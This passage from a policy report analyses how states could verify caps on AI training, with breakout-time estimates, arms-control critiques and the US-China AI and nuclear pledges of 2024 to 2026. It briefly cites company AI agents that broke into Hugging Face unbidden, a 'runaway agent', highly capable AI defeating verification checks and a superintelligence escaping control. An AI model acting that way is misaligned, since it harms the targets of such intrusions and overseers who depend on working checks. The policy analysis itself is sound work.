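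**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Their proposed agreement would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These measures could work well if researchers in a secret project were frightened of what they were building, but less well if the project employed only a few loyal people.

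Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to overcome every obstacle they identified, but many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other national intelligence | Large data centres and signs of secret projects | In use |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Secret projects and false declarations | Possible with little preparation, but of uncertain value |
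| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Whether declared chips are present and switched off | Routine at nuclear sites |
| Power meters and similar sensors | How much computing took place | Needs development, but could work with existing chips |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchanged | Needs development, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Security features in chips | A detailed record of each chip's work | Basic versions are common, but secure ones need development |

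Baker and colleagues expect that, until the devices improve, a determined state could probably get round them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that can withstand secret tampering by a capable state.

Governments could verify a complete shutdown sooner than a slowdown. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power without new technology, but to verify a slowdown, they would need to know what the chips were computing. Under the MIRI draft, chips must stay off if inspectors cannot check their use. Keeping chips off would be very expensive for companies that sell AI services, and governments might be tempted to accept weak checks instead.

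Delay could also make verification harder. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to speed up AI research much by themselves. If Amodei is right that AI now helps build its successors, inspectors would also have to check what existing models were working on, and nobody yet knows how well they could do that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to protect checks from highly capable AI that is trying to defeat them.

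### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a state needs, after it starts to break a limit, to reach the capability the limit was meant to prevent. For a limit on training, it is roughly the length of the forbidden training run. If the run needs *C* operations, and the state has *N* chips that can each do *r* operations a second and spend a fraction *u* of that speed on useful work, the time in seconds is

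*T* = *C* / (*N* × *r* × *u*).

Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation. Then 10,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would train the model in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take about 29 days.

A state that starts cheating just after inspectors leave will go undetected until their next visit. The gap between visits plus the time other governments need to respond must therefore be shorter than the breakout time. If governments need 14 days to confirm a violation and stop it, inspectors would have to visit the site with 10,000 chips only every 275 days, but the one with 100,000 chips every 15 days. If the response took 60 days, even permanent inspectors at the larger site could not prevent a breakout.

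Stopping a training run within fourteen days would be fast. Under the MIRI draft, a suspected state has up to five days to explain itself and another day to open a site once the council requests an inspection. That leaves about a week for the council to agree and for someone to stop the training.

More efficient algorithms shorten both the breakout time and the longest gap allowed between visits. The table assumes that efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, and that a response still takes 14 days.

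| Years of progress | Breakout time, 10,000 chips | Longest gap between visits | Breakout time, 100,000 chips | Longest gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 289 days | 275 days | 29 days | 15 days |
| 1 | 96 days | 82 days | 10 days | Too late |
| 2 | 32 days | 18 days | 3 days | Too late |
| 3 | 11 days | Too late | 1 day | Too late |

"Too late" means the state would finish before the others could respond, even if they detected the violation at once. Progress can also come in a single jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. A similar discovery would reduce the 289 days to about 40, possibly without the inspectors knowing. Faster chips also shorten the breakout time, so the draft restricts research on both chips and algorithms.

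The draft's own limits are much lower than 10²⁶ operations. In the illustration, 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in about three days and the limit on further training of an existing model in about seven hours. Occasional visits could not catch training runs this short, so the draft requires continuous monitoring at declared sites. The low limits still provide a margin of safety, because a state that had just crossed 10²⁴ would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ with the same chips.

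These breakout times are rough estimates. Nobody knows how many operations would produce a dangerous model, and if the true number is a tenth of the one assumed, every breakout time is a tenth as long. A state might also take longer than the formula predicts, since its first attempt could fail or its researchers could be out of practice after years without large training runs.

Governments could lengthen breakout times by keeping fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They rejected this option because it would also end most safe uses of AI, and chose to rely on monitoring instead.

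### The "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, doubt that monitoring can work. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine a system closely to tell them apart. But AI is also used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, so a close examination would reveal far more than whether the country was keeping the agreement.

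Nuclear technology occupies a fairly isolated part of the economy, so an IAEA inspector who visits a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. By contrast, Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspectors checking an advanced AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and its owner's plans for it. A rival could use that information to copy the model or to find weaknesses in weapons that depended on it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

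The first feature matters less for a cap on training. The MIRI limits apply equally to a model that plans deliveries and one that plans air strikes, so inspectors need to know how many operations the owner used but not what the model is for.

The second feature is harder to avoid. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft requires developers to show inspectors all their code and data, which is close to what Vaynman and Volpe think states will refuse. Military and intelligence agencies also own powerful computers they would not want foreigners to examine. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but a government that wanted to cheat would choose one of those sites.

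Baker and colleagues hope that technology can solve this. A sealed device that both governments had examined could study a chip's activity and report only whether it complied with the agreement, without revealing the model or the data. If such devices worked, they would take AI at least partly out of the dead zone. But they are still among the methods that need the most development, so Vaynman and Volpe's objection is stronger against an agreement signed this year than against one signed in five years.

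### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe would make military uses of AI easier to recognise, without limiting AI itself. They propose an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would set common standards for AI in weapons. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or keep records of their decisions that people could understand. Members would audit one another and refuse to share military AI with countries that did not follow the standards.

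Their best evidence that policy can separate two uses of a technology comes from rockets. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put missiles in hardened underground silos at remote sites to help them survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. This made it much easier for observers to tell a missile from a space rocket, although neither government had made the change to help inspectors.

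Companies might join for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it could have lost $600 million a year if other countries had shut it out of their markets. Governments, which are large buyers of AI, could similarly refuse to buy from companies that ignored the standards.

A state can cheat by leaving watermarks off its AI weapons. Missile silos are visible because missiles need protection, but an AI weapon works just as well without a watermark. Audits could discourage cheating, but auditors would have to search for unmarked military systems among civilian ones, which is the problem the cartel was meant to avoid.

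Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel would work only if cheating brought a small and brief advantage and the first state to reach AGI could not eliminate its rivals. The cartel would therefore be most useful where nobody could gain a decisive strategic advantage and governments already had less reason to fight over AI. It could still reduce some nuclear dangers under those conditions. For instance, if software for tracking missile launchers had to run on distinctive hardware, China could estimate how much of it the United States had. The estimate might reassure or alarm Beijing, but it would reduce Beijing's uncertainty.

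### Would a limit reduce the risk of nuclear war?

A limit that both sides trusted would remove much of the pressure to attack first or to rush untested AI into the armed forces. But it would also create a new kind of crisis, in which one side suspected the other of breaking the limit.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects compare. Suppose a race carries a 0.5 per cent risk of a nuclear exchange each year. A limit lowers this to 0.1 per cent in normal times, but there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a serious suspicion. The limit lowers the total risk only if fewer than 4 per cent of these suspicions end in a nuclear exchange. If 2 per cent do, the total risk is about 0.3 per cent a year. If 10 per cent do, it is about 1.1 per cent, more than twice the risk from the race.

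Breakout time has a large effect on that percentage. Governments with nine months to deal with a violation can demand an explanation, send inspectors and impose sanctions before anyone considers an attack, but if they have only ten days, they may feel that they must attack on the first evidence or not at all. A badly enforced limit in a world full of chips might therefore be more dangerous than a strict limit in a world with few.

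It also matters whether an innocent state can clear its name. Baker and colleagues mention that other states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But an innocent state might refuse an inspection to protect military secrets. Suppose a suspected state has a 10 per cent chance of being guilty, and nine in ten guilty states would refuse inspection. If one in five innocent states would also refuse, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to only about 33 per cent, and a government that attacked after every refusal would be wrong two times in three. If better devices protected secrets so well that only one innocent state in 50 refused, a refusal would raise the chance of guilt to about 83 per cent. Inspections that protect secrets could therefore make a mistaken attack less likely and an agreement easier to sign.

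A government that detected a violation could respond by restarting its own training. If China began a forbidden 29-day run and the United States detected it after 15 days, the United States could start an identical run at once and finish about two weeks behind. This would end the agreement, but the United States wouldn't have to bomb a nuclear power. The response is reasonable for a government that mainly fears domination by its rival, provided that two weeks isn't long enough for the rival to gain a decisive advantage. It wouldn't help a government that expects any superintelligence to escape control, because the second run would produce another one. A limit that governments adopt because they fear extinction is therefore more likely to depend on force than one they adopt because they fear each other.

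Scher and colleagues mention that a violator could be stopped without missiles if American and Chinese officials installed switches in each other's data centres, letting each side permanently shut down the other's AI chips. The switches would act fast enough however short the breakout time, but either government could also use them as a weapon in a war over Taiwan. A government that feared this might remove them in a crisis, which would look exactly like the start of a breakout. Baker and colleagues suggest that such devices should work only if several parties approve. This would prevent one government from acting alone on a false alarm, but the suspected state would have to be left out of the group whose approval was needed.

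## What governments have agreed

No government has accepted a cap on AI training. The existing agreements are short statements about human control of nuclear weapons, a United Nations resolution that no nuclear-armed state supported, and a promise by the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. None legally binds a nuclear-armed state.

### The decline of nuclear arms control

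Governments made most of these promises while older nuclear agreements were failing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says the main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American doubts that the US arsenal was still large enough given China's build-up.

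In May 2026 the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. In October a UN committee called on the nuclear powers to carry out their duty to negotiate disarmament. According to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), 150 countries voted in favour. China, Russia and North Korea voted against, and the United States and France abstained.

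The end of New START matters most for states that fear losing their second-strike capability. Russia can now respond to the threat of AI-guided targeting by building as many launchers as it can afford, which would make a disarming first strike harder. But the United States might respond to a growing Russian arsenal with no agreed limit by building more weapons itself. China was never a party to the treaty, so its build-up had no agreed limit even before the treaty ended. President Trump has also announced a large expansion of American missile defences, called Golden Dome, and France plans to enlarge its arsenal.

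### The 2024 statement and other pledges

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, writes in Mint that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. China is wary of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing to it meant China had to differ publicly from Russia. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva earlier in 2024 to discuss AI risks, without significant results.

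Other governments have made similar pledges, but they do not all promise the same thing.

| Who and when | What humans must control | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint political statement |
| France and Britain, as a long-standing policy | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Declared national policy |
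| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | The whole of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) | Non-binding resolution |
| India, October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement to a UN committee |

The American and Chinese wording addresses only the danger of a machine ordering a launch. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, which by most accounts left the final decision to a small crew, would arguably have satisfied it. The wording does not cover software that advises a president or chooses which warnings an officer sees. The French and British pledge is better on this point because it also covers the actions that inform a decision.

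None of the pledges includes a way to verify compliance. A foreign inspector would have to examine the software inside a nuclear command network, which a government would be extremely reluctant to show a rival. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), called the 2024 statement an important point of agreement. The statement does not stop either country from integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, and Saalman noted signs that both were doing so.

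Sullivan values the statement mainly as proof that the two countries can manage a risk together while they compete. That seems fair. Neither government was known to want a machine in charge of its arsenal, so the statement probably changed little in either country's nuclear plans. But it gave later negotiators wording that both sides had already accepted.

### Votes at the United Nations

Mexico tried to turn the principle into a broader rule. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (Resolution 80/23, 2025) demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States would also report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies.

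The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Most of them gave reasons. Russia thought the Assembly should not discuss the matter until the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan complained that the resolution did not address dangers outside NC3 or differences in how states run their systems.

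The complaint about benefits has some basis. The resolution mentions that AI could help verify disarmament, but not that it could help an officer recognise a false alarm. Some governments without nuclear weapons made the same criticism. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a transcript from the Assembly's disarmament committee, records that Switzerland voted in favour but wanted more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the original text much less ambitious to win over the nuclear powers, which rejected it anyway.

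But a missing sentence about benefits is a weak reason for France and Britain to oppose a demand so close to their own declared policy. RSIS suggests another motive, that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. The wording could also have caused difficulty, because some might interpret "human control and oversight" of a whole command network as ruling out software that sorts satellite data faster than any person could check.

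The resolution put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India, which had abstained, told the disarmament committee in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. India also said it was ready to turn its policy of never using them first into a legal agreement with other states. Such an agreement could reduce fear of a disarming first strike if rivals believed it, but it would not remove the ability to carry one out.

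The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control on 4 December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. These votes and declarations show that most governments want machines kept away from nuclear decisions, but the countries that would have to change their practice have accepted no duty to do so.

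### The dialogue and incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The most direct response to the danger of a misread AI incident was an alert system that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American export controls on chips. Trump and Xi met at the White House four days after the proposal.

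The two governments then published almost matching accounts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November. It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

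The difference in names is mostly cosmetic, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Still, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House claimed the leaders had agreed on the American term, which the Chinese text does not use. More importantly, neither announcement defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one, so a government could wait a week to report a runaway agent and still claim to have honoured the agreement.

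On 10 November Bessent said he hoped to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also said that the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

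The presidents met on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month, so the promised exchange may have been the presidents' own conversation.

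The conversation produced an understanding, if Bessent's account is right. He told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement from the summit includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports only Xi's more general wish that AI always remain under human control.

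The understanding goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional war, which is one way an AI race could lead to nuclear use. If a machine could not start a major operation near Taiwan, it could not start the war that might turn nuclear. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and nobody has publicly defined "major". Software that automatically responds to a suspected intrusion in a military network probably isn't launching a major operation, but it could provoke one. Because the understanding is oral, either government could also remember it differently in a crisis.

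### Proposals for a hotline and for limits on cyberattacks

Some of the missing detail appears in proposals by two academics who have taken part in a US-China dialogue on AI and national security. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run the dialogue since 2019, and its work informs official discussions. AsiaOne reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, which appeared shortly before the September summit.

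Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and another country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The Cuban missile crisis led to a similar remedy. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, so their governments set up a direct link in 1963. But a link helps only if someone answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Automated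 cyber exchanges could be over in minutes, before the leadership had made that decision.

A call also has to be believable. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington ordered an intrusion into one of their networks. Washington would certainly deny it if innocent, but would also deny it nine times in ten if guilty, so a denial lowers the officials' suspicion only to 47 per cent. Records showing that a company's agent acted alone could be more convincing. If an innocent government could produce convincing records 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one could fake them only 20 per cent of the time, such records would lower the suspicion from 50 to 20 per cent.

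The channel would therefore work much better if AI companies could trace their own agents faster than OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face, because the US government cannot tell China what happened until it knows itself.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants to prevent the worst incidents rather than explain them afterwards. She argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang also wants explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems.

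These rules would make one kind of accident less likely, but they don't cover two others. An official could still order an attack on the rival's command network, and the victim might fear a disarming first strike whoever had given the order. A ban on all such attacks would address that fear, but intelligence agencies would resist it and it would be very hard to enforce. The rules also concern weapons that governments control, so they would not cover a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents belonged to a company that had not told them to do it. To cover such cases, each government would have to accept responsibility for securing the AI its companies run.

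Jiang also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for very different degrees of automation. This may be the most useful of the proposals, because it would make promises both leaders have already made more specific. A definition could say, for instance, how long an officer must have to review a warning and whether the officer must see the original sensor data. Negotiating it would be awkward, since each side would have to reveal something about how its system works.

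The two governments are organised differently for such talks. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other bodies, and Treasury Secretary Bessent has led the talks on the channel.

### Confidence-building instead of arms control

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, not arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that a war is less likely to start by accident. The agreements do not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

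This is a more reasonable standard, and it explains why the two governments could agree so quickly. Each sees AI as central to its rivalry with the other. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. But a 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalation. A measure that reduces the chance of an accident without slowing research suits both.

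Confidence-building helps less if the fear is well founded, for instance if American AI were about to expose China's submarines. A channel for reporting incidents wouldn't solve the commitment problem either.

Perry World House is more hopeful about future agreements. In November 2026 it launched a project to find measures that China, different kinds of US leaders and the other nuclear powers might accept. It doubts that Cold War arms control can be rebuilt for three nuclear peers, but thinks concern about AI has created an opportunity. It suggests that agreements on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons might be easier to reach than agreements on either alone. The November 2024 statement supports this view, but the vote on Resolution 80/23 counts against it, at least for agreements that the nuclear powers do not write themselves.

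Perry World House disputes the common objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy. It argues that the speed at which armed forces adopt AI matters more than the speed of invention, and that they adopt it slowly. It also argues that AI's commercial origins help, because companies' testing standards are partly public and an agreement can refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

The reply about speed is convincing for warning systems and command centres, where new software may take years to enter service. It is less convincing for incidents that begin in a laboratory, because a company's AI agents could reach a foreign military network within months of a technical advance, even if no army had adopted the technology.

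### No limits on speed or on attacks

No agreement between the United States and China limits how fast either may develop AI, how much computing power it may use or how capable its models may become. Neither has promised not to attack the other's AI facilities, a commitment that Michael Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium would require. The UN Charter's general ban on the use of force covers data centres, but it did not stop Iran from bombing Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. The current agreements therefore do little about preventive attack, and they do not reduce the fear that a rival's AI will destroy a state's ability to retaliate.

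The Trump administration rejects limits mainly because it wants to stay ahead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews. Bessent argues that the lead is also the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The administration also objects to international control itself. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the US vote against a second UN resolution, which asked states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI and provided for three days of talks in 2026. The disarmament committee approved it by 166 votes to 5. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but warned that this one could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".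 At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that week in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may accept rules agreed between two leaders while opposing those written by an international body, which would leave some room for a bilateral deal.

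Beijing has voiced more support for safeguards than Washington. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged them at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. But China insists that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. A limit that froze both countries' AI development would preserve the American lead. A limit on computing power would require close tracking of chips, and Beijing already associates such tracking with American efforts to hold it back.

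Neither government has explained why it has not offered to spare the other's data centres. One likely reason is that each might want the option of attacking them if its rival came close to a decisive advantage. Each would also have to decide which sites to protect, which is harder because some data centres serve armed forces as well as civilian customers.

US export controls on China are the only significant outside restraint on the pace of AI development, and Washington kept them out of the September talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries.
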